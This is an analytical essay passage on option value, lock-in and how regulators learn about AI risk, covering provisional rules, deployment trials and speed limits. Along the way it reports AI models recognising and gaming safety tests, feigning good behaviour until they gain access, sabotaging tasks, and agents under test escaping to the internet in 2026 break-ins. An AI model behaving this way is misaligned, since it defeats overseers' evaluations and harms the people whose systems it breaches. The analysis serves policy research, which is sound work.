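*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle with the same structure as the provisional rule, in which society pays a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information arrives. In the example the premium is 2. Whether it is worth paying depends on *q*, so a principle of paying it whenever some loss is irreversible would sometimes lead governments to the wrong choice.

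### What learning contributes

Traeger's rule gives the same answer when the permanent rule is the "project". The permanent rule has a net present value of 10, because it costs 10 and averts an average loss of 20. A regulator who postpones it and learns nothing would impose it after the delay, paying 8 and losing another 20*q* on average to lock-in. The simple option value is the improvement over never regulating, 12 − 20*q*. The study reduces the loss from 8 + 20*q* to 6.56 + 16*q*, so the quasi-option value is 1.44 + 4*q*.

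| *q* | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Sum | Net present value | Dixit-Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 12 | 13.44 | 10 | 3.44 |
| 10% | 1.84 | 10 | 11.84 | 10 | 1.84 |
| 15% | 2.04 | 9 | 11.04 | 10 | 1.04 |
| 21.5% | 2.30 | 7.70 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.64 | 6 | 8.64 | 10 | 0 |

(These formulas hold for *q* up to 60 per cent. Beyond that, a regulator who had learned nothing would no longer bother to impose the rule after the delay.)

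The quasi-option value rises with *q*, even though lock-in makes waiting worse, because false reassurance does less damage when *q* is high. If a dangerous system has already caused irreversible harm, the regulator loses nothing more by wrongly dropping the rule. The study helps more only because postponing has become worse. Someone who cites a high quasi-option value as a reason to delay is therefore assuming that delay is justified.

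Hanemann showed in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that this option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. If *q* is 15 per cent, the study is worth 2.04 to a regulator who has already decided to postpone, but only 1.04 to one who can still choose between a permanent rule now and waiting, because without the study the second regulator would have imposed the rule at once.

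Learning is also only part of the case for delay. When *q* is zero, waiting saves 3.44 compared with a permanent rule, but 2 of that is the avoided cost of the rule during the delay. If *q* is below 10 per cent, a regulator should prefer waiting to a permanent rule even without the study. Between 10 and 12.5 per cent, waiting is the best policy only because of what the regulator will learn from the study. Above 12.5 per cent, the study is still useful, but the regulator should have a provisional rule in force while it runs.

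Other numbers would widen or narrow that band, and economists have few measurements from elsewhere to guide them. The OECD chapter cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Corrigan and colleagues found a larger effect at Clear Lake in Iowa, where they asked residents how much they would pay for cleaner water now, knowing that they could wait a year and learn more about the benefits. The chance to learn was worth more than 75 per cent of what people were willing to pay, though only 158 people took part. This result illustrates that a protective policy can also be worth postponing.

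### If the government cannot withdraw the rule

The provisional rule has looked good partly because the regulator could always repeal it. Suppose instead that repeal fails with probability *r* after a quiet result. When it fails, society still bears the burden of a rule that the regulator no longer wants, so the average loss from the provisional rule becomes 8.56 + 1.44*r*. If repeal always fails, the loss is 10, the same as for a permanent rule, so the provisional rule is never worse than the permanent one.

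The 1.44 is small because the study sometimes misses dangerous systems. Sixty-eight of the 100 regulators get a quiet result, and if none of them can repeal the rule, they lose a total of 544. But 4 of those 68 face dangerous systems, and keeping the rule prevents losses of 400 for them. The net loss is 144, or 1.44 per regulator. Once the chance of failed repeal is included, waiting beats the provisional rule if *q* is below 12.5 per cent plus 9 per cent of *r*. With an even chance that repeal fails, this threshold is 17 per cent.

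Better evidence makes repeal matter more. Suppose the true state became known with certainty at the end of the delay. Keeping the rule in the safe state would then have no benefit. The provisional rule would lose 3.6 + 6.4*r* and waiting would lose 1.6 + 20*q*. With an even chance of failed repeal, waiting would be better for any *q* up to 26 per cent. So people who expect research to settle the question soon have more reason to worry about permanent legislation than those who expect the results to remain inconclusive.

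### Rinehart's case for waiting

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies real-options theory to AI bills. He starts from the pacing problem, the widening gap between fast technology and slow law. He thinks the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise, because a regime that changes with each innovation risks getting governance wrong. Many policy people instead want to close the gap by legislating faster.

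He argues that regulators hold a "regulatory real option". They can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more, so anyone judging a new regulation should also consider the flexibility regulators would keep by waiting. He quotes the economists Hall and Khan, who observe that people deciding about a new technology choose at each moment between adopting it now and deferring the decision, rather than between adopting it and rejecting it.

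Rinehart also denies that waiting leaves AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and also points to consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. If an agency can respond to an alarm under its existing powers, the harm is less likely to be locked in before anyone acts, and this lower *q* favours waiting. But existing powers lower *q* only if they can stop the harm in question, and a product recall, for example, could not retrieve published model weights.

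Rinehart admits that keeping the regulator's option open leaves companies uncertain, and that many of them would like clear rules. If that uncertainty added a loss of 1 to waiting in the example, the provisional rule would beat waiting whenever *q* was above 6.25 per cent, instead of 12.5 per cent. But he argues that poorly drafted state laws could leave everyone worse off than the uncertainty does. A provisional rule would not remove the uncertainty either, since companies would not know whether it would last.

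Rinehart answers critics who say the risks are too great for waiting by arguing that regulators already have robust tools and that speculative risks belong at the federal level. On existential risk, he writes that "detection is more important than prevention". In the example, that holds only if detection comes early enough. If *q* is 100 per cent, a regulator who waits has an average loss of 20 even with a perfect detector, the same as with no detector and no rule. Rinehart's argument therefore depends on *q* being low. He offers existing law as the reason to think it is, but does not estimate how quickly harm could become irreversible.

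### When an option can no longer be exercised

An option has no value once its holder cannot use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that many decisions made in stages are not real options. A real option requires a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful choice when the time comes.

A regulator who waits may fail all three tests. The right to act later is credible only if the legislature can pass a law, or an agency already has the power and staff to intervene. The choice is meaningful only if intervening would still prevent the harm. The analogy with finance is weakest on the downside, because the buyer of a call option can lose no more than its price. A regulator who waits when *q* is 50 per cent has an expected loss of 14.56, which is more than the loss from adopting the permanent rule.

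*Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking how far a later action could still achieve similar benefits with similarly low harms. The benefits may shrink gradually during a delay, or nothing like the original action may remain possible. In the example, the simple option value reflects this by falling from 12 when *q* is zero to 6 when *q* is 30 per cent.

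Some advocates of waiting accept this criticism and want governments to spend the delay preparing. *Radical Optionality* recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's information, legal authority and competence, so that it can regulate well if the need becomes clear. Bullock (2026), a research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, presents the same position as an alternative both to leaving AI companies alone and to restricting frontier models until developers prove them safe. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* makes a similar point about firms. A company that simply waits stays flexible but develops no ability of its own, while one that runs a pilot will be better placed when it decides whether to commit.

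If preparation in the example lets the regulator act faster after an alarm and so cuts *q* from 20 to 10 per cent, the loss from waiting falls from 9.76 to 8.16. Preparation is then worth up to 1.6 to a regulator whose only options are to wait with or without it. But the provisional rule loses 8.56, so waiting with preparation is the best policy only if the preparation costs less than 0.4. Someone who favours building capacity instead of regulating has to show that it would lower *q* substantially at a low cost.

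### Release as an irreversible step

Rinehart applies the option argument to regulation, and others have applied it to the technology that a government might regulate. The OECD chapter cites Wesseler, who suggested that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had a positive quasi-option value. The chapter also notes that climate policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, since neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor the climate that existed before the warming can be recovered. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) sets a climate exercise in which waiting stops being worthwhile once the penalty for irreversibility is large enough. It concludes that, in general, waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, and that acting early is better when learning is slow and tipping points may arrive fast.

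For AI, the irreversible project could be the unrestricted release of a powerful system, in which case standard real-options theory would favour delaying the release. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that the theory predicts delay whenever uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up investment while acknowledging that misalignment could be catastrophic. He explains this as a race in which each country tries to pre-empt the other.

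In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) let the regulator choose between allowing immediate release and first requiring a trial in a sandbox, a restricted setting. After a trial, the regulator has the option to allow public release or withdraw the system, based on the results. A company might also release a system in stages, which fits less well into a model where the project either happens or doesn't. Hanemann warned that some of his conclusions need changing when development can take any level between none and full.

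Treating release as the irreversible step can change the advice even for a regulator who thinks the danger is unlikely. Suppose the regulator puts the probability of danger at 5 per cent, below the 10 per cent action threshold, and so rejects a permanent rule. If release is completely irreversible, *q* is 100 per cent and a later rule would be useless. Waiting then loses 5, the same as never regulating.

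A provisional rule does slightly better, with an average loss of 4.84. Of 100 such regulators, all lose 2 during the delay, 23 get an alarm and lose 8 more, and 1 is wrongly reassured and loses 100. In Traeger's terms, unrestricted release has a net present value of 5 compared with a permanent rule, but postponing it has a simple option value of 3 and a quasi-option value of 2.16. These add up to 5.16, just enough to justify postponing a release that looks worthwhile on average. Arrow and Fisher described the same effect for the environment.

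The margin is so thin that small doubts about repeal can eliminate it. At 5 per cent, 77 of the 100 regulators get a quiet result and only 1 of them faces dangerous systems, so a rule that stays in force after a quiet result is almost always unnecessary. Each percentage point of *r* adds about 0.05 to the average loss. If the chance that repeal will fail is more than about 3 per cent, this regulator should allow the release. The regulator at 20 per cent would still prefer the provisional rule to waiting even if repeal were certain to fail, provided *q* was above 21.5 per cent. Two people who agree about both *q* and *r* can therefore disagree about a provisional rule, because the one who thinks the danger less likely expects to lose much more if the rule is never repealed.

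## Whether knowledge comes from time or from deployment

The study in the invented example takes time, but it gives the same result whether or not companies release their systems during the delay. Other evidence may depend on release. If people can find out whether an AI system is dangerous only by using it, a rule that keeps the system out of use also prevents them from learning this.

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) distinguished two kinds of learning while defending Arrow and Fisher's work on irreversible development against the economist A. Myrick Freeman. Learning is independent if the information comes from something other than the development itself, such as a research programme, and dependent if only development produces the information. The prospect of independent learning strengthens the case for holding back, as Arrow and Fisher had said, but the prospect of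 dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, which Freeman had pointed out and Fisher and Hanemann considered obvious. More recent writers call these learning by waiting and learning by doing.

Fisher and Hanemann use offshore oil as their example of learning by doing, because a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a structure under the seabed holds enough oil to sell. The medicinal value of wild plants is different, because biologists can study the plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental decisions resembled the plant example. In those decisions the main uncertainty is about what development would destroy, whereas a company that drills learns mostly about what it would earn.

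Even when learning requires development, they added, the policy depends on how much development it takes. Freeman had assumed that any development at all would reveal everything. In that case, a single well is enough. The need to learn is a reason to develop a whole oil field only if the information keeps growing with the scale of the project.

### When time brings the evidence

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) has the most detailed treatment of learning by waiting in the case of AI. In its model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, each sector that has already switched is unable to switch back with probability η. This probability plays much the same role as the lock-in probability in the invented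 example.

Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it were. While no disaster occurs, Bayes' rule in continuous time implies that μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ), so the odds of disaster fall at a constant proportional rate λ. This formula does not depend on the number of sectors using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society would learn just as quickly if nobody adopted it, partly for simplicity and partly because people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

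A sector should switch when the extra output it gains this year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If both technologies suit all sectors equally well, the condition is

*N* − *O* > μλη × [*O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1)*N*/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

*N* and *O* are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the rates at which those outputs grow, and ρ is the discount rate. *D* is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the new technology's output. The bracket is therefore a stuck sector's total loss over all future years: the old output it can no longer produce, plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

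Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the condition with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser misuses as well. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and damage would range from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. They try two growth rates for the new technology, and their formula gives these paths.

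| Year | Probability of disaster, if none so far | Sectors using a technology that grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using one that grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 13.2% | 0 | under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, which is what Acemoglu and Lensman mean by calling it convex. The reason is that expected damage is proportional to μ. Each time μ halves, a sector can tolerate roughly twice the damage, so the small fall in μ from 5.3 to 3.3 per cent brings in half the economy, while the much larger fall in the first decade brings in almost nobody. (The condition for this speeding-up is the wrong way round in Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper. The published version has it right: adoption accelerates as long as the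 new technology's growth advantage is below a limit that rises over time.)

The slower case takes 40-odd years partly because both technologies are equally productive in year 0, so at first there is nothing to gain by switching even if the risk is tiny. If the new technology started out 50 per cent more productive, then under the same formula 12 per cent of sectors would switch at once and all of them would have switched after about 29 years.

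Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption, as it does in the table after the first two decades or so. One reason they give is that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a sector stuck with it loses more. The other is that when growth is nearly as high as the discount rate, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it. The result requires damage that exceeds the technology's output. With smaller damage, faster growth means more adoption.

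The example also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 4 per cent, a permanent loss that grows by 3.8 per cent a year is worth 500 times its first year's value, compared with 71 times if it grows by 2.6 per cent. At 5 per cent, the faster technology should reach every sector after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36, so the paradox no longer holds for the dates of full adoption. Faster AI can call for slower adoption in the model, but this result would be a weak basis for a law.

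The learning is also slow. After two years without a disaster, the probability falls only from 20 to 18.4 per cent. The regulator in the invented example, who needs a probability below 10 per cent to do without a permanent rule, would have to wait about 16 years. Anyone who uses this model to support a short pause has to assume that λ is far higher than 5 per cent a year, or that research during the pause will produce new evidence.

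If companies bear only part of the damage, they switch too early. They may also switch in the wrong order, since a use of AI that is disastrous for democracy can be profitable for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, but the government would need to know each sector's damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that a simpler policy can improve on no regulation. The government lets the less dangerous sectors choose freely and bans the technology in the others until a set date. They leave for future work the possibility that people would learn from early adoption in a few sectors.

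### When only use brings the evidence

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society learns about AI's harms by deploying it. In his two-period model, using AI everywhere for one period brings a benefit *b*, and if AI turns out to be harmful, it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Society chooses how widely to adopt AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this by the second period equals the share of the economy that adopted it in the first, so the chance is zero if there was no adoption.

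In this example, *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and the discount factor δ (the present value of a benefit of 1 in the second period) is 0.9. If nobody could learn anything, society should adopt AI as long as the probability of harm μ is below *b*/*d*, or 25 per cent.

Suppose first that society can abandon AI after the first period. Full adoption yields *b* − μ*d* in the first period and reveals whether AI is safe. Society continues only if it is, which adds δ(1 − μ)*b*. The total is positive if μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*), which is 1.9/4.9, or 39 per cent. So someone who thinks the harm 35 per cent likely should still adopt AI everywhere to learn whether it is safe, despite expecting a loss in the first period.

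The denominator in the conference draft is mistakenly given as *d* − δ*b*, which would raise the limit to 61 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance of harm, which is below that limit, the draft's own objective gives 1 − 2 + 0.45, a loss of 0.55. The published version, Gans (2025), keeps the main conclusion that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, and more strongly so when adoption is reversible.

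If adoption is irreversible, society has to go on using AI wherever it has adopted it, even after discovering the harm. Full adoption is then best only if μ is below *b*/[(1 + δ)*d* − δ*b*], which is 1/6.7, or 15 per cent. Above that, society should adopt AI in only part of the economy, then expand if no harm appears. Such a partial trial is worthwhile up to a probability of about 28.6 per cent. (The draft's formula gives 33 per cent, but at 30 per cent every possible trial has a negative expected value.)

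Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for the kind of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where evidence arrives without any adoption. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period under each assumption. The last column assumes that lab learning always discovers the harm if there is one.

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
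|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | 69% | None |
| 27% | None | All | 45% | None |
| 35% | None | All | None | None |
| 45% | None | None | None | None |

Two people can agree that harm is 20 per cent likely, that adoption is irreversible, and on every cost and benefit, yet reach different conclusions about adoption. Someone who expects to learn from laboratories should want no adoption yet, while someone who expects to learn only from use should want AI in about two-thirds of the economy. Much of the disagreement between those who would hold AI back and those who would release it and see may come from this difference in how they expect to learn, and making either side more or less worried would not resolve it. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, waiting is already better than full adoption if the laboratory would catch more than about 37 per cent of harmful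 technologies.

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn by doing also brings people's preferred policies closer together. If nobody could learn anything, someone who thinks harm is 20 per cent likely would adopt AI everywhere, and someone who thinks it is 27 per cent likely would refuse it. If they can learn from use, both prefer a partial trial.

Gans gives his two periods almost equal weight, which does not suit a short trial of a technology that people will use for decades. Reversibility matters more when the later period is longer. If the time after the trial were worth ten times as much as the trial itself, the limit for full reversible adoption would rise from 39 to 79 per cent, because society would lose little in the trial and could gain for much longer. The limit for full irreversible adoption would fall from 15 to 3 per cent.

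"Reversible" in this model means only that society can stop using AI. It still suffers the damage done during the trial. If *d* is 100 instead of 4, the limit for full reversible adoption is 1.9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent when nobody can learn, so the chance to learn less than doubles the risk worth taking. If the harm were extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the trial.

In a commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans uses his argument to support a more modest policy than general acceleration. He recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that harms appear while it is still possible to limit them.

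### A limit on speed

Real regulators will probably learn from both time and deployment. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two in one model. A company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology, which may mean developing it further or deploying it more widely. The company learns more as it scales up and as time passes, and the two can interact. For instance, a side effect may become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough. In the model, scaling up is irreversible, and the company knows at least as much as the regulator.

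Their proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the company may scale the technology up to a maximum level without paying anything, but no further. The maximum never falls, because nobody can undo the scaling, but how much it rises depends on what the regulator has learned. The regulator sets it by working out the path they would follow if they controlled the technology themselves and had only their own information. In Gans's irreversible case, which roughly illustrates the result, a regulator who thinks harm is 20 per cent likely would allow 69 per cent adoption in the first period, then remove the limit if no harm appeared or freeze it if harm did.

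Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy. The first is that no tax, subsidy or cap has a better worst case than the speed limit. They compare worst cases because the regulator does not know what the company will learn privately or exactly what it wants, and the worst case covers all the possibilities. If the company knows no more than the regulator, the best possible result is the regulator's own plan, and the speed limit achieves it. If the company knows more, it may choose to go slower than the limit. The company is keener to scale up than society is, so anything it learns that makes it hold back would make society want to hold back too, and the result is at least as good as the plan.

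The second theorem concerns time-consistency. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to abandon it partway through. Many policies are not time-consistent. For example, a company that expects the regulator to revise a tax can speed up or slow down to influence the revision. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and best in the worst case, even when the company's preferences are uncertain. A government can therefore follow it without having to bind its successors.

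Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show why a tax alone can fail badly, using a model in which all learning comes from development. As long as no disaster occurs, the company may grow just optimistic enough at each step to continue, even though a regulator with the same belief would stop. They call this "weak optimism". It arises most naturally when harms are rare and extreme, as with a pandemic or a market crash, because long quiet periods are then normal even if the technology is dangerous. A hard limit protects against this because the company can't exceed it, however optimistic it becomes.

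The theorems rest on strong assumptions. The technology has only two possible states, beneficial and harmful. The regulator can see how far the company has scaled up and can enforce the limit perfectly. There is only one company, so no rival can overtake it. The company's interests must also roughly align with society's. It may suffer less from a harmful technology, or gain more from a beneficial one, but it never profits when society loses. A company that would profit either way would scale up to the limit whatever it knew, so society would do no better than under the regulator's plan.

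The theorems also leave the regulator to decide where to set the limit, which is the hardest question. Answering it still requires a starting probability and some idea of how evidence will arrive. If the regulator learned nothing from either time or scale, the limit would never move. Koh and Sanguanmoo say it is an open question where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling up had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, shortly before the break-ins by AI agents being tested became public.

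### Where evidence of misalignment comes from

Misalignment does not fit neatly into either of Fisher and Hanemann's examples. Biologists can study a rare plant without anyone clearing the forest, but a future AI system does not exist until a company builds it. Research on today's models can reveal how misalignment arises in general, though someone has to train a particular, more capable system before researchers can find out whether it is misaligned.

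Developers can test a system after training it and before releasing it, so laboratory evidence depends on development but not on deployment. A rule that delays release still allows this testing, while a rule that stops companies from training more capable systems leaves researchers without those systems to test. Supporters of a training pause can reply that building the system may itself be the dangerous step, for example if someone steals the weights, but they then have to accept slower learning.

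Gans thinks laboratory findings carry over when the processes under study stay the same in the real world, as they largely do for drugs and building codes. They carry over less well when people adapt. An experiment might show that AI makes it harder to assess students and so weakens their motivation, but miss the new ways of learning that students develop over several years. When the concern is misalignment, the AI system itself may behave differently if it recognises the test. This doesn't make the evidence any more dependent on wide release, since developers can also try to make tests harder to recognise.

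The next stage is internal use, in which a company's staff can give a system real work, with real files and permissions, for months before the public sees it. This is more realistic than most tests and exposes fewer people than a public release. It still carries risk, because an AI company's network is one of the places where a misaligned system could do the most damage. The agents behind the break-ins of summer 2026 were also still being tested, so they caused harm and produced evidence without any public release.

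Wide release exposes a system to more tasks, and more varied ones, than testing does. A fault that occurs once in a million tasks has only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 tasks, but it will almost certainly appear in 10 million tasks of ordinary use. Release also shows how systems affect institutions and each other. This is a strong argument for learning by doing when the first few occurrences of a fault do limited damage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, saying that AI's risks are real but "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

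That claim is much less convincing for catastrophic misalignment. Public use can warn of a catastrophe only if dangerous systems usually cause smaller trouble first and people recognise it as a warning. Some systems probably would cause such trouble, but one that behaved well until it had enough access to do serious harm would not, and a million uneventful uses would then be little evidence that the next one was safe. Acemoglu and Lensman's rule that no news is good news has the same weakness, since the absence of trouble is reassuring only to the extent that a dangerous technology would have caused some by then.

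A developer can also run a trial between laboratory testing and full public release. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer can release a system to a limited group of users in the first period, and the chance of learning something useful is (*n*/*K*)^α, where *n* is the number of users, *K* is the number that would make learning certain and α is below 1. If α is a quarter, a trial with one-hundredth of *K* has a 32 per cent chance of producing information, and a trial with one-tenth has a 56 per cent chance. The first users add the most to this chance, so a small trial can be worth running even when a full release is not. Gans instead assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises in direct proportion to adoption, which is one reason the trials in his irreversible case are so large.

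Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented the paper, people found it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about social risks. They now cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real case. However, they assume in their model that the developer can withdraw the system after the trial. That is plausible if customers use the system through the company's servers, but not if they receive the weights.

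Most of the useful evidence about catastrophic misalignment probably comes from laboratories, internal use and restricted trials, though wide release probably adds some evidence about faults that begin small. No one has measured how much each source contributes. The answer also depends on the rule, because bans on public release, outside trials and training each cut off different evidence.

### A rule that cuts off evidence

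In the invented example so far, the provisional rule has not affected the study. The rule's average loss was 8.56, compared with 10 for a permanent rule, because the regulator could drop it after a quiet result.

Now suppose that some of the alarms come from ordinary use, which the provisional rule prevents. The study still gives an alarm in 80 per cent of dangerous cases without the rule, but in only 50 per cent with it. Everything else stays the same.

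After a quiet result from a study that weak, the chance of danger is still 13.5 per cent. Keeping the rule adds another 8 to the loss but prevents a harm of 100 if the danger is real, so it is worth keeping whenever the chance of danger is above 8 per cent. The regulator therefore keeps it whatever the study finds and loses 10, the same as with a permanent rule. Dropping it after a quiet result would raise the average loss to 14.08.

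A rule meant to be temporary has become permanent, although the legislature is free to repeal it and nobody has acted in bad faith. The regulator said the rule would last until there was reassuring evidence, but under the rule no result can be reassuring enough. A sensible reading of the evidence can therefore keep a bad rule in place, even without the politics that critics of early regulation usually worry about.

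This makes waiting the best policy over a wider range of lock-in probabilities. A regulator who waits, with no rule in force, keeps the better study and loses 6.56 + 16*q* on average, where *q* is the lock-in probability. When the provisional rule left the evidence intact, waiting was better only if *q* was below 12.5 per cent, but now it is better up to 21.5 per cent. At a *q* of 17 per cent, for example, the provisional rule used to be the best policy, but the regulator should now wait and lose 9.28 on average instead of 10.

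The provisional rule is better than a permanent one only if the study catches more than about 72 per cent of dangerous cases while the rule is in force. The rule can lose this advantage by suppressing a small amount of evidence, since a fall from 80 to 72 per cent is enough. Anyone who proposes a temporary restriction should therefore be able to say what evidence will come in while it applies and what result would end it.

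If *q* is above 21.5 per cent, however, the regulator should impose a rule even if doing so suppresses evidence. Waiting would produce a better study, but too many of its alarms would come too late.

They may do better by allowing a restricted trial under the rule. Suppose the trial restores the study to 80 per cent but carries some risk of lock-in. The average loss is then 8.56 plus 16 times the chance of lock-in during the trial, so the trial is worth allowing if that chance is below 9 per cent. If unrestricted release would carry a 30 per cent chance of lock-in, the limits on the trial have to remove at least 70 per cent of that risk.

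## How much a delay is likely to reveal about misalignment

Evidence about misalignment can come from laboratories, trials or wide release, but a government deciding whether to wait also needs to know how much evidence a year or two will bring. It can estimate this before the delay begins, even though it cannot know what the evidence will show.

### Forecasting one's own learning

In the invented example, the regulator starts with a 20 per cent probability of danger. The study has a 32 per cent chance of giving an alarm, which would raise that probability to 50 per cent, and a 68 per cent chance of a quiet result, which would lower it to 5.9 per cent. Weighted by their chances, the two later probabilities average 20 per cent, the same as the starting figure. This holds for any evidence and for anyone who follows the rules of probability. If the regulator expected to be more worried next year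 on average, they would already have a reason to be more worried today.

Someone who is sure what another year will show about the danger of misalignment should adjust their estimate now, raising it if they think the danger will become obvious to everyone and lowering it if they think the fears will prove overblown. Their certainty is not a reason to wait, because the case for waiting depends on how much the beliefs they might later hold differ from one another.

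The same arithmetic limits how often evidence can change a person's mind. A sceptic at 1 per cent has at most a 10 per cent chance of ending up at 10 per cent or higher, because otherwise the average of their possible later beliefs would exceed 1 per cent. If they use the example's action threshold of 10 per cent, they have at least a 90 per cent chance of still opposing the rule after the research, however good it is. A worried person at 40 per cent can expect at most a two-thirds chance of falling to 10 per cent or lower.

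One measure of the spread is the variance, the average squared distance between later beliefs and today's. Perfect information would move the regulator's belief to either 0 or 100 per cent, giving a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The study gives 0.042, so it resolves about 26 per cent of the regulator's uncertainty. The weaker version, which catches only half of dangerous cases, resolves 7.5 per cent.

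*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues against using a single probability for AI risk. It argues that uncertainty about the risk comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and illustrates the difference with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but could be as high as four in six.

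Learning would then narrow that range, though nobody can say beforehand which end will move. Looking at one of the three doubtful sides changes the range to between two-sixths and four-sixths if there is a star, and to between one-sixth and three-sixths if there is not. This matters to a regulator only if the action threshold lies inside the range. With a threshold of 10 per cent, even the bottom of the original range, one-sixth, would justify the rule, so looking at more sides could not change the decision.

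### What each state predicts

A regulator who wants to forecast how much they will learn has to write down, before the results come in, how likely each finding is in the dangerous state and in the safe state. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds of danger by that ratio gives the new odds. Writing the probabilities down early also makes it harder to decide afterwards that one had expected whatever happened. For the coming year, the regulator might write the following, where the numbers are invented like those in the rest of the example.

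| Finding in the coming year | Chance in the dangerous state | Chance in the safe state | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger if it happens | Probability of danger if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers train a model to deceive its overseers | 95% | 95% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Pre-release tests catch a leading model sabotaging its task unprompted | 40% | 15% | 2.7 | 40% | 15% |
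| Misaligned behaviour causes a serious incident in real use | 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% | 16% |

There is about a 70 per cent chance that the tests find nothing and no incident occurs in the first year. The probability of danger would then fall to 12 per cent (assuming that the two kinds of evidence are independent), which is still above the threshold. On these numbers, the regulator knows from the start that a one-year delay will not change the decision to regulate, so it has no value as a source of evidence. A second year without findings or incidents would lower the probability to 7 per cent. The chance of two such years in a row is about even, so a two-year delay has a good chance of changing the decision.

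The model organism in the first row has a ratio of 1 because competent researchers can probably train a model to deceive people whether or not ordinary training produces deception. Its value to the regulator is mostly indirect. For example, if practice on model organisms raised the share of dangerous systems that tests catch from 40 to 60 per cent, a test that found nothing would lower the probability of danger to 10.5 per cent instead of 15.

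Pre-release tests examine the system that a company means to sell, so they can measure how often it misbehaves. They are good at identifying systems that misbehave openly, but bad at telling a harmless system from a harmful one that recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models now regularly recognise tests. Suppose half of the dangerous systems that the tests would otherwise catch recognise that they are being tested and behave well. The tests then catch 20 per cent of dangerous systems, and a pass lowers the probability of danger only from 20 to 19 per cent.

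Incidents in real use are better evidence than laboratory tests that a system will do harm outside a laboratory, but they are much weaker evidence of why it did so. A careless operator, a badly specified task and a system with goals of its own can all produce the same damage, so the likelihood ratio for misalignment depends on how often the first two would have produced it anyway. Until someone investigates, even a frightening incident may have a ratio not far above 1.

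Even if a dangerous system would probably have caused an incident by now, a year without a reported incident is reassuring only if someone would have noticed one and the public would have heard about it. If only half of all incidents become public, a quiet year in the table leaves the probability of danger at 18 per cent instead of 16. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew in late May 2026 that models under test were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. A second alert came on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue, but none of this was public that month.

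### What forecasters expected to learn by 2030

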